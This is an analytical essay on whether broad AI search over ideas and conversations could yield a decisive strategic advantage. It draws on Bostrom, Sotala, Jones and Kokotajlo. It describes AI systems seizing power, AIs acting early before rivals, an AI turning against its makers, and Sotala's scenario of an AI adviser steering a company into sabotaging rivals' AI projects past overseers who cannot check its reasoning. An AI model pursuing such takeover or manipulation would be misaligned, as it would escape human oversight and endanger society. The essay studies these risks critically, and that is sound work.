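# Could broad search over ideas and people give an AI system a decisive strategic advantage?

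## The claim and the steps it depends on

Broad search means looking through a very large number of ideas, records or people for useful connections that nobody has made yet. AI systems are unusually well suited to this because they can read far more than any person, talk with a great many people, and compare what they take in. The claim is that a system searching on a large enough scale could give itself, or whoever runs it, enough of a lead to dominate everyone else.

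Suppose a system has read every published paper and talks regularly with millions of people. A chemist complains to it about a coating that peels off in salt water. Months earlier, a boat-builder told it about a way of preparing the surface that the builder thought too minor to write up. The two have never heard of each other, but the system has stored both conversations and can match them.

People already make links of this kind, mostly by luck. In the mid-1960s, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, could not explain why the noise in a radio antenna was about 7.5 kelvin when they expected 3.3. They ruled out New York City, the Milky Way and the after-effects of a nuclear test, removed a pair of pigeons, and taped over the antenna's riveted joints. After almost a year, according to Wilson's Nobel lecture, Penzias mentioned the noise to Bernard Burke of MIT while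 they were talking about something else. Burke remembered hearing of theoretical work by P. J. E. Peebles at Princeton. After a phone call, Penzias and Wilson received an unpublished preprint with calculations showing that radiation left over from a hot early universe should fill all of space. The antenna had been picking up this radiation. Network researchers would call Burke a broker, someone who connects groups that have no other link to each other.

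Much of the answer was already in print. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted leftover radiation at 5 K in 1949. Penzias (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, said neither Bell Labs researcher knew of their work. In 1961 an engineer named E. A. Ohm had published a receiver temperature 3.3 K higher than it should have been, which drew little attention. Someone who had read everything could, in principle, have connected the prediction to the anomaly four years before Burke did. Two theorists, Doroshkevich and Novikov, came very close in 1964. They had both pieces, having calculated the radiation and looked up Ohm's article, but they misunderstood the article and concluded that the temperature today must be near zero. When somebody finally made the link, it led to a Nobel Prize but gave nobody power over anyone else.

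### Two bars for a dangerous lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom had an AI project in mind, but *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the term to a state superpower. The advantage needed depends on the era. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, gives the example of a technology that was good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be now. The entry also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may also have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

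An AI could do a lot of harm without dominating the world, for example by wrecking civilisation and perishing in the process. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) therefore adds a lower threshold, *major strategic advantage*, defined as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala's summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines "catastrophic" as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

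A major advantage is much easier to reach through broad search than a decisive one. One dangerous connection between two lines of microbiology might be enough for a major advantage, but it is hard to think of one that would be enough for a decisive one. An AI system may also have reason to act before it can gain a decisive advantage. Sotala imagines two AI systems, each able to reach a decisive advantage if it prepares for long enough. The longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

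### Whose lead it would be

In one version of the claim, an AI acts for itself, and in another, a company or state uses the AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same split in expert views on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor to build such a system to gain overwhelming power, and assume that its operators can keep it under control. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same pace of progress but think control will fail.

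The versions of the claim differ in what is left to do after the discoveries are made. A state already has laboratories, an army and people who follow orders, while an AI acting alone has to find people willing to build and test things for it, or do without them.

In practice the line may be hard to see. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. In one of the chapter's scenarios, Google follows such an adviser, step by step, into sabotaging other people's AI projects and becoming the dominant world power. Broad search makes this drift easier, because the case for a recommendation may rest on millions of documents and conversations that no human overseer could go through. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects shareholders to face the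 same problem, because the AI managers of an automated company would know everything about it while the owners would know roughly nothing.

### Why people search narrowly

Reading time is the most obvious limit. One standard dataset on inorganic materials, a single field of science, contains 1.5 million articles. Someone who read ten a day for forty years would finish about 146,000, or a tenth. Comparing the articles with each other would take even longer, because *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is over a trillion pairs for 1.5 million articles.

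People cope by specialising, and they tend to notice what lies near their specialty. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, measured how strong this tendency is. They built a network of papers, the materials and properties named in them, and their authors, then simulated random walks through it. A walk starts at a property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity, jumps to a random paper that mentions it, then to a random author or material in that paper, then to another paper, and so on. If many walks lead from a property to a material, scientists are well placed to think of the two together, through their own past work, their reading or a co-author. Walks rarely cross between literatures that share no scientists.

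The model used only papers published before 2001 to pick, from about 100,000 materials, the 50 most likely to turn out to have a given property. Sourati and Evans checked the picks against discoveries up to 2018. Precision was about double that of an earlier model trained on the text of the abstracts. For COVID-19 treatments, 36 to 38% of the model's picks had entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only approach.

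Only part of the gain comes from knowing where the scientists are. The materials model still beat the older, text-only model by a good margin when its walks ignored authors. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in the abstracts were misleading the older model. The balanced version did best, though, which fits the idea that discoveries depend on where scientists are. The result shows where scientists look but leaves open whether the areas they pass over hold anything of value.

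Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, cite the same research to argue that this habit delays discovery. They write that when the people who know the different parts of an important materials innovation are several human connections apart, discovery slows by more than half on average, and in some cases by more than a decade.

Conversation is even more limited than reading. Someone who had a proper talk with one new person every working day would meet about 250 people a year and 10,000 in a career, with no time to keep up with any of them. Nobody can follow two live conversations at once, and according to an article in Big Think, a discussion turns into a series of monologues at 10 to 12 people. Holding a senior position does not help much. Dwarkesh observes that the head of Google runs the company from filtered reports, dashboards and summaries,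 and cannot take in what hundreds of teams are learning from their customers.

Even organisations that collect conversations in bulk have lacked enough people to listen to them. A tapped phone was of little use until someone made sense of the call. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Mass Spying*, argued that AI removes this limit, because a model can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page and search millions of conversations. An organisation with such an archive could search it for connections no one has made as easily as it could search for dissidents.

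### The six steps

Getting from unmade connections to world domination takes six steps.

| Step | Sections that bear on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Valuable connections remain unmade. | Models of search over combinations of ideas; What papers and patents show about unmade connections; What studies of human networks show |
| 2. An AI can find them much faster than people can. | Models of search over combinations of ideas; Tests and results of AI systems that look for new ideas |
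| 3. It can tell the good ones from the bad. | Tests and results of AI systems that look for new ideas |
| 4. It can get people to act on them. | What studies of human networks show; AI systems that find, match and persuade people |
| 5. Rivals do not soon catch up. | Arguments on whether a lead in discoveries becomes decisive |
| 6. The resulting lead is large enough to dominate. | Arguments on whether a lead in discoveries becomes decisive; Whether better information makes for better strategy |

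No published work appears to make this full argument. It has to be assembled from parts that different people wrote for different purposes, and the links between the parts deserve as much suspicion as the parts themselves.

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory come closest to covering the first three steps, for ideas and for states. They compare the costs of searching for a faster way to factor large numbers, which could be used to break codes. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might at the very best produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that an AI system could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. If the total were $300, each candidate would cost 30 cents. The AI could then match the team's return per dollar even if each of its attempts were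 about three million times less likely to succeed.

That ratio depends on two conditions. First, checking a candidate must take almost no time or resources. Generous and colleagues limit the argument to problems where this is true, though one of their examples, new ways to identify undersea vehicles, would seem to need testing at sea. Second, each attempt must have some chance of success, even if it is tiny. If every candidate is a variation on a method that cannot work, a thousand attempts will all fail. Generous and colleagues admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would find. As of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough with the potential to undermine American military superiority, though they add that a country that had one would try to keep it secret.

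*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, supports the half of the argument about searching over people. It notes that people find partners through advertising, networking and blogging, which are all slow and noisy, and suggests that AI helpers could do orders of magnitude more speculative matchmaking by using private profiles of what each person wants and can offer. Forethought hopes this would help society at large, but warns that the same profiles would also be useful for surveillance.

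Step 4 is easy to underrate, but a match is only a suggestion until somebody acts on it. Penzias and Wilson were desperate for an explanation and made the call, but an official who hears that a rival agency holds the missing piece may not. Dwarkesh avoids this problem by imagining a fully automated firm, in which the workers and managers are copies of AI models. A central model learns from every copy's conversations, and an idea found in one part of the firm reaches all the others at once. He thinks it is not inevitable that the first such firm would take over the whole economy, since a firm that grows too large can lose touch with what the market wants. He is only "25% sure" that the picture is roughly right. At the other extreme, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a project could reach a decisive advantage through propaganda and persuasion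 alone.

Step 5 concerns the clock-time lead, which is how long a rival needs to reach the leader's current position. The usual case for steps 5 and 6 comes from the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues report that its adherents say any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen once AI systems do most AI research. On this view, the leader then uses its better AI to develop new weapons and defences, until it can disable every opponent easily and at little risk.

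The borrowed parts of the argument fit worst here. That story depends on AI improving AI, and a lead in broad search has no such feedback built in. Finding a better coating, for example, does not help anyone find the next useful connection. For the argument to work, either the discoveries must improve the search itself, as better algorithms or chips would, or the leader must keep them secret while still using them.

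The advantage would also have to be very large. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

The conclusion needs all six steps, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold about 26% of the time. At 90% each, they would all hold about 53% of the time. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The steps also come in degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. With a very rich flow of discoveries, for instance, a shorter lead in clock time might be enough.

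If one of the steps fails, that rules out only this route to a decisive advantage. Sotala's chapter is largely a catalogue of other routes, several of which involve no broad search. The AI might still gain a major advantage, which requires much less. A catastrophe does not require rivals to stay behind for long, so step 5 is mostly unnecessary, and step 6 requires only the ability to do the world terrible damage rather than the ability to rule it.

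## Models of search over combinations of ideas

### Counting the combinations

A store of a million notes contains about 500 billion pairs, by the same formula that gave over a trillion pairs of articles. A person who spent a minute on each pair, without stopping, would need about 950,000 years.

Suppose the same million notes are divided among a thousand specialists, each of whom knows a thousand notes that none of the others know. Each specialist can form about 500,000 pairs, so the group can form about 500 million, or 0.1% of all possible pairs. Every other pair joins notes known by two different people, so nobody can examine it without talking to another specialist or reading outside their field. A system that holds all the notes can form about a million times as many pairs as any one specialist, although it has only a thousand times as many notes.

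Most of the pairs are useless. When the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof reportedly asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!"

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built a theory of growth on this problem. New ideas in his model come from crossing old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties, and each success can be crossed again. Developing an idea also takes research effort. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the economics of innovation, a society in the model usually has the resources to investigate every possible new idea at the beginning. Later, the possible crosses far outnumber those anyone has the resources to investigate. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to process potential ideas into usable form,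 much more than by the ability to generate them. If so, an AI that only proposes more combinations would add to a supply of ideas that is already too large to investigate.

An AI might still help by letting each researcher reach more of the stock of knowledge. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models this reach with a parameter *φ* between 0 and 1. If the world's knowledge amounts to *A* units, one researcher can reach *A* raised to the power *φ*. With a million units and *φ* at 0.5, that is a thousand units, the same as each specialist above. Better search tools raise *φ*, and at 0.75 the researcher can reach about 32,000.

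A different parameter, *θ*, determines how the number of possible combinations translates into discoveries. When *θ* is zero, discoveries grow with the logarithm of the number of combinations, which makes them proportional to the knowledge a researcher can reach. The move from 0.5 to 0.75 would produce 32 times as many discoveries. When *θ* is above zero, discoveries grow exponentially with the knowledge a researcher can reach, and the same move produces a far larger gain. The same improvement in reading can therefore mean a good research tool or an explosion in discoveries, depending on *θ*, which nobody has measured directly.

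### How much better the best find gets

More combinations are useful to a leader only if they lead to better ideas. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives a theorem about how much the best idea improves as more combinations are evaluated. He treats each combination as a draw from a probability distribution of values. *K* is the number of combinations evaluated so far, *Z* is the value of the best one, and *F̄*(*x*) is the probability that a single draw is worth more than *x*. Extremely valuable ideas are rare if *F̄*(*x*) falls slowly as *x* rises (a heavy tail) and vanishingly rare if it falls quickly (a thin tail).

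By the theorem, the distribution of *K* · *F̄*(*Z*) approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1 as *K* grows, so the chance that the product is at least *m* approaches e⁻ᵐ for any *m* ≥ 0. The draws must be independent and come from the same continuous distribution, which can have any shape.

*F̄*(*Z*) is the chance that the next draw will beat the best so far, so by the theorem, that chance is about 1/*K*. After a million draws, the next one has roughly a one in a million chance of setting a record. Continuing from a million draws to a billion would produce about seven more records on average (the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9).

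The shape of the tail determines how much each record improves on the last. The typical best value after *K* draws is the *Z* that solves *F̄*(*Z*) = 1/*K*. For an exponential distribution, *Z* is proportional to ln *K*. Going from a million draws to a billion raises ln *K* from 13.8 to 20.7, which makes the best find 1.5 times as good. A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail, in which *F̄*(*x*) is *x* raised to the power −*β*. With *β* at 2, *Z* grows with the square root of *K*, so the same increase in draws raises it from 1,000 to about 31,600, making the best find 32 times as good.

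Jones (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, derives the growth rule for several other distributions. The last column shows the result of applying the theorem to the standard form of each.

| Distribution of values | Best find grows roughly with | Gain from a million to a billion draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | ln(ln *K*) | 1.1 times |
| Normal | √(ln *K*) | 1.3 times |
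| Exponential | ln *K* | 1.5 times |
| Lognormal | e raised to a multiple of √(ln *K*) | 3.5 times |
| Pareto, *β* = 2 | √*K* | 32 times |
| Pareto, *β* = 1 | *K* | 1,000 times |

If one searcher evaluates a thousand combinations for every one that a rival evaluates, and both draw from the same distribution, the leader's best idea will be better than the rival's about 99.9% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. But if the tail is exponential, the leader's best idea will typically be only 50% better. A battery that holds 50% more charge would sell very well, but it wouldn't give its maker a decisive strategic advantage. A 32-fold improvement might, at least in a field like weapons or code-breaking.

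If the leader has a thousand times as many notes as a rival, rather than a thousand times as many draws, it has a million times as many pairs to search. If the rival has examined a million pairs and the leader a trillion, the leader's best find is twice as good under the exponential tail and 1,000 times as good under the Pareto tail with *β* at 2. But a thousand rivals who pool their results search as broadly as a leader with a thousand times the draws of each, and scientists who publish already do something like this.

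The theorem is about the single best find, but the number of good finds may matter more. The expected number of finds above a fixed bar is *K* times the chance that a single draw clears it, so a thousand times as many independent draws give a thousand times as many such finds, even when the tail is thin. A leader might gain more from 10,000 modest improvements to its factories and software than from one spectacular idea.

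Assuming that draws are independent probably overstates the advantage of broad search. In a store of a million notes, each note appears in 999,999 pairs, and if the note is wrong or useless, most of those pairs are too. The 500 billion pairs are therefore equivalent to far fewer than 500 billion independent draws. Jones leaves correlated draws for later work, but expects the result to hold if the correlation falls quickly as combinations have less in common.

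The paper's evidence on whether the values of ideas have a Pareto tail or a thin one is indirect. An older model by the economist Samuel Kortum assumed a Pareto tail. Each new record is a large proportional jump, so an economy can grow steadily on a constant flow of valuable ideas. With a thin tail the jumps are small, and steady growth needs more and more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which seemed to fit Kortum's model. But in 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to American inventors, and the number of academic publications has grown by 3 to 4% a year since 1970. Jones reads this growth as support for thin tails. It is some support, but he concedes that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents, and a growing number of small ideas does not rule out a few enormous ones.

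Broad search can still be useful when tails are thin. In Jones's main result, a searcher evaluates every possible *subset* of *N* ingredients, so *K* is 2ᴺ. The logarithm of *K* is then proportional to *N*, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the best find, even under an exponential tail. Such a search soon becomes impractical, because 50 ingredients already have about a quadrillion subsets. Jones suggests that researchers can quickly reject bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves, and he calls the ability to evaluate ideas "the decisive constraint". An AI that could rule out whole families of combinations without checking each one would gain much more from breadth than one that had to check pairs one by one.

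### A loop that looks for connections

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, describes how a language model could do this kind of search. Gwern wrote it in response to Dwarkesh's question about why models that knew so much had seemingly made no major discoveries. People have ideas in the shower, the essay observes, about things they were not trying to think about, while a language model does nothing until somebody gives it a task. Gwern suggests a background process that runs all the time:

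1. Pick two concepts at random from a large store.
2. Ask a model to find a deep and non-obvious connection between them. The suggested prompt asks, among other things, whether the two are analogous, whether they are the same problem in different fields, and whether they contradict each other.
3. Ask a second model, acting as a critic, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
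4. Add the good results to the store, where they can become half of a future pair.

In the earlier example of the peeling coating, the first step would happen to pick both the chemist's complaint and the boat-builder's trick, and the second would propose trying the trick on the coating. The critic would then have to decide, without being able to test the proposal in salt water, whether to add it to the store.

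Gwern's rough upper bound is that a model that daydreams might cost users 20 times as much. This figure is a guess based on the human case, and no experiment supports it. It is hard to reduce the cost by sampling only pairs that look related, because the most distant connections may be the important ones. Pairs that the system has already rejected may also be worth revisiting as the rest of the store changes.

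The fourth step gives the search some of the feedback it would otherwise lack. Each result added to a store of a million notes creates a million new pairs. If one pair in a million is good, each good result leads on average to one more. At a lower rate the chain dies out, and at a higher rate good results multiply until the system runs out of computing power or capacity to check them. This assumes new notes are as likely as old ones to form good pairs, which is optimistic because later results in a chain may be variations on earlier ones.

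Gwern also thinks competitors would find the results hard to copy. A rival can train a cheaper model on a leading model's answers, but only if it knows what to ask, and the most valuable daydreams would answer questions nobody had thought of. This would help a leading developer that wanted to keep its results to itself.

### Whether checking is easier than generating

The loop works only if the critic can recognise a good connection more easily than the generator can produce one. Gwern's example is a pun, which is easier to laugh at than to make up. Factoring is a mathematical example, since finding the two primes whose product is a very large number is hard, but multiplying them to check is quick. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the general point that anyone who can check answers can also generate them, by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the extra work in generating an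 answer is the search. P versus NP is the open question of whether some cleverer method can always avoid that search.

How far this carries over to science and engineering depends on the field. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a biology task, about stretches of genetic code, in which the models almost never produced a valid answer but several could tell valid answers from invalid ones. Gwern's proposal depends on models being better at checking answers than producing them in this way. In other cases, checking is harder. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of generating false news articles with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. An article from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents to write and 17.9 cents to check, and for articles from the cheapest models, checking cost over 100 times as much as writing. Checking a proposed link between two obscure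 papers seems closer to fact-checking a news article than to checking an answer to the factoring problem.

At this scale, even a critic that is right nearly all the time can approve far more bad pairs than good ones. Suppose one in a million of the 500 billion pairs is a real and useful connection, which makes 500,000 good pairs. A critic that approves all of these but also one in a thousand bad pairs would let through about 500 million bad pairs, so only about one in a thousand approved pairs would be good. For at least half of the approved pairs to be good, the critic could approve no more than one in a million bad pairs.

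A second critic of the same quality would cut the bad survivors from 500 million to 500,000, and a third would leave about 500, if the critics' mistakes were independent. But two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and even a fairly objective check can fail systematically. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had AI models write programs to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. On 27 of the 28 puzzles that the models solved only when they could answer directly, at least one version of the system had a program that reproduced every worked example but failed the test.

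The searcher could rank the candidates and test only the best, instead of accepting everything above a threshold. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates that if the checker's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, picking the top candidate out of 4,096 gives about half the gain that a perfect checker would give. If quality is normally distributed, a perfect checker could get the same result from fewer than 20 candidates, so more than 99% of the breadth is wasted. The calculation also assumes that the correlation holds at the extremes. If the checker greatly overrates some candidates, a search through 500 billion will find them. Gwern has the same worry and calls the loop "dangerously self-adversarial".

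The loop's feedback makes mistakes more harmful because bad results also enter the store and become halves of new pairs. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call one version of this the contamination trap in *NOVA*, a mathematical model of systems that generate, check, store and retrain. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer, but the critic still approves bad candidates at the same rate. If the hit rate in the example fell from one in a million to one in ten million, only one survivor in 10,000 would be real. The critic therefore has to keep improving to maintain the share of survivors that are real.

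Repetition also makes discovery less efficient in Avestimehr and colleagues' model. A generator keeps returning to the discoveries it finds easiest, so the resources needed for *D* different discoveries grow as *D* to the power *α*, where *α* is above 1 and depends on how unevenly the generator spreads its attempts. If *α* is 2, a thousand times the resources yield only about 32 times as many discoveries. Going through the pairs in a list avoids exact repeats, but different pairs can still lead to the same idea. Retraining on accepted results can make the problem worse, because the system becomes increasingly likely to repeat its early discoveries. The model's remedy is to keep pulling the generator back towards its original, broader range.

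Candidates that survive screening still have to be tested. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) describes the usual process, in which inexpensive screening of a large pool is followed by a small budget of accurate but expensive checks, such as repeating an experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl work out how to spend that budget. A predictive model ranks the candidates by their chance of success, and the researcher tests them from the top down, stopping at the first success or when the chance of success times the payoff falls below the cost of a test. If a success is worth a million dollars and a test costs $10,000, a candidate needs at least a 1% chance to be worth testing, so a survivor from the example above, with a chance of one in a thousand, would not qualify.

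In this model, better prediction reduces the number of tests needed, so a good AI can get more out of the same laboratory. But a laboratory that can run only 100 tests a year cannot run more, however many ideas are waiting. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats testing as one of four stages of research where a bottleneck can hold back the whole process. The need for testing capacity favours a state or a large company that already owns laboratories over an AI acting alone.

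A leader in a hurry may be tempted to skip the tests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating work, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts raise the cost of checking it. It also argues that economic pressure will lead firms to use AI output without checking it. A searcher who used the surviving connections in the example without testing them would be relying on about a thousand false connections for every true one.

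### Why firms might stop reaching for distant ideas

The models so far assume that a searcher with better tools will search more widely, but competition may change that. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas fails more often, but a success is a bigger advance and earns larger profits. A firm that succeeds has a monopoly until the next innovator replaces it. A distant combination also opens up new territory for other firms, so more of them follow and the innovator is replaced sooner. Each firm picks the distance at which the extra profit from going a little further just balances the extra risk of failure and the shorter monopoly.

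In the model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. This makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, which encourages firms to combine more distant ideas. But it also makes research cheaper for everyone, so more firms join in, innovations arrive faster, and monopolies don't last as long. Beyond some level of automation, this second effect can outweigh the first, and firms return to safer combinations of nearby ideas. In the main simulation, the distance between combined ideas peaks when AI does about 80% of research tasks. In another, where distant discoveries create more openings for followers and crowding slows researchers down less, it peaks at about 25%. Knowledge growth in that simulation keeps speeding up after the peak, because small advances come more often, but starts to slow when AI does about 70% of the tasks.

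Bazzichi and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. The reversal also depends on the assumption that distant discoveries open up more opportunities for followers than nearby ones do. Without that assumption, more automation always leads firms to search further out.

A leader that can keep its discoveries secret is close to that exception. Rivals cannot build on discoveries they don't know about, so the leader has less reason to fear that a bold discovery will hasten its own replacement. The model includes no such firm, since every firm can buy the same AI at the same price. But its logic suggests that a secretive leader could keep pursuing distant ideas while its competitors crowded into nearby ones, and would then face less competition where the advances are largest.

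### When it pays to collect broadly

Pairs are the simplest combinations, but many useful things need a dozen components at once. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) studied what happens as someone collects components one at a time. Their data covered 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools. They measured a component's usefulness by how many products someone could make with it, given the rest of the collection.

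In cooking, a kitchen with a third of the ingredients can make only 597 of the recipes on average, about 1%. Recipes with many ingredients are the hardest to make, because any missing ingredient rules them out. Cayenne appears in more recipes than cocoa (7,950 against 4,801), but its recipes need more ingredients on average (10.6 against 7.2). So cayenne is more useful than cocoa in a full kitchen but less useful in a small one.

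In general, if a collection grows by some factor, the number of products of *s* components that use a given component grows by that factor to the power *s* − 1. Tripling the collection triples the number of two-component products that use cayenne, but multiplies the number of ten-component ones by nearly 20,000. This is probably the strongest argument for breadth in any of the models, because a rival with a third of the leader's components can make about a third of the one-component products, but only about one in 59,000 of the ten-component ones.

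The advantage takes time to appear. Fink and colleagues compared a short-sighted collector, who always takes the component that is most useful now, with a far-sighted one, who takes those that will be most useful later. For words, the choice of strategy made almost no difference. In cooking, the short-sighted collector could make twice as many recipes at first, but the far-sighted one ended up ahead by a factor of two. In software, the short-sighted collector led by a factor of ten early on but ended up behind. Broad collecting therefore suits a searcher who can wait, and a well-funded AI project can wait more easily than a start-up.

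It also exposes a weakness in the daydreaming loop, which joins only two things at a time. Gwern expects larger combinations to build up because a good pair goes into the store and can then join a third idea. He thinks combinations with no interesting smaller grouping may be too rare to worry about. But the far-sighted collector wants the components that look useless early on, such as Lego axles before any wheels turn up, and a critic that judges each pair on its own would tend to throw them away.

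The comparison is limited because Fink and colleagues count products without considering their value, and their model assumes a recipe book that already lists which products work. A searcher for new ideas has no such book, so it must also check which combinations work.

### The numbers that decide it

The models leave open three quantities that determine whether broad search is worth doing: the hit rate, the cost of verification and the shape of the tail. Let *h* be the hit rate, *f* the share of bad pairs that the critic wrongly approves, *g* the cost of generating and screening a pair, and *t* the cost of a real test. If the critic never rejects a good pair, each real discovery costs about *g*/*h* + (1 + *f*/*h*)*t*.

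With the example's hit rate and critic, each real discovery would cost about $101,000 if each pair cost a tenth of a cent and each test cost $100. Nearly all of that money would be spent testing false leads. Generating pairs for free would save only $1,000, whereas a critic that made a tenth as many mistakes would cut the total to about $11,000. With the original critic and a hit rate of one in a billion, each discovery would cost about $101 million.

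The return on the search depends on the tail of the distribution of discoveries' value. If the tail is thin, most discoveries are worth roughly the same, so whether $101,000 is a good price depends on what a typical one is worth. If it is heavy, a few discoveries carry most of the value, and a searcher could lose money on thousands of duds and still gain far more than it spent. A heavy tail also means that the critic does much more harm when it rejects a good idea by mistake, because the strangest proposals may be the most valuable.

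## Arguments on whether a lead in discoveries becomes decisive

### How a leader might outrun everyone

An AI system could make thousands of valuable discoveries and gain no lasting power from them if rivals made the same ones a few months later. Bostrom's case for a decisive lead, in *Superintelligence*, therefore compares how long takeoff lasts, meaning the time an AI project takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with how far behind the next project is. If takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it lasts ten years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several would end up in control, makes much the same comparison for AI systems that seek power.

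Bostrom also thought an AI would keep a lead better than a human organisation could. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), sets out his reasons and disputes them. Employees pursue their own interests and leak secrets, whereas the parts of an AI system could all share one goal. A rival who learns of a better method also needs time to switch to it. Wu replies that rivals can make progress without stealing anything, and that resisting domination is easier than achieving it. Breakthroughs also take time to produce power. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world.

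*Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use to take over: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Broad search contributes most directly to technology research, and through it to economic productivity. It should also help with hacking, since many attacks combine several small flaws and an attacker can quickly check whether a combination works. An archive of private conversations would help an AI manipulate the people in it. But Bostrom treats intelligence amplification as especially important, because an AI that has it can use it to acquire the others. Broad search contributes to intelligence amplification only if it turns up better algorithms or chips.

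Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four routes to a decisive advantage, three of them sudden:

- **Hardware overhang.** Computers become powerful enough for general intelligence before anyone knows how to program it. Once somebody finds the algorithm, thousands or millions of AIs can run on machines that already exist.
- **Speed explosion.** AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and design the next generation sooner.
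- **Intelligence explosion.** An AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still.
- **Gradual shift.** People hand over one task after another because machines do them more cheaply, until AI systems run large parts of society.

Broad search could start a hardware overhang by finding the missing algorithm, perhaps by joining ideas from two distant fields. It would do less for a speed explosion, which is limited by how fast factories can make the new hardware. It fits the gradual route well, since people will give more to do to a system that keeps finding valuable connections, and the system never has to get ahead of another AI on that route. An AI might also turn against its makers to gain something less than world domination. Sotala suggests that it might want only to act more freely, or to be able to defeat other AIs' attempts to take over.

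### Kokotajlo's argument for a slower takeoff

Bostrom's comparison favours the leader when takeoff is fast. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, expects months to years from language models, because they need lengthy training, and thinks a decisive lead is less likely as a result. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that it could happen anyway. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted Paul Christiano's expectation that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument has five steps:

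1. Since the Industrial Revolution began, a technological lead of 30 years would have been enough to take over the world.
2. When progress speeds up, the lead needed shrinks in proportion. At 10 to 100 times the pace, it is between 3 years and 0.3 years (about four months).
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length today, and an AI project could have one too.
4. The leader has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that matter.
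5. So there is a reasonable chance that some project will be able to take over the world. Kokotajlo put it at more than 30%.

For step 1, Kokotajlo points to warships. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer designs soon made those steamships obsolete too. He also imagines all of Germany in 1939 arriving in 1910, and guesses that it would have about a 90% chance of beating the rest of the world combined. He says he is no historian, but the claim is plausible. However, it leaves out that a real leader's rivals can watch, copy and spy for the whole 30 years, whereas the world of 1910 could not have watched Germany rearm.

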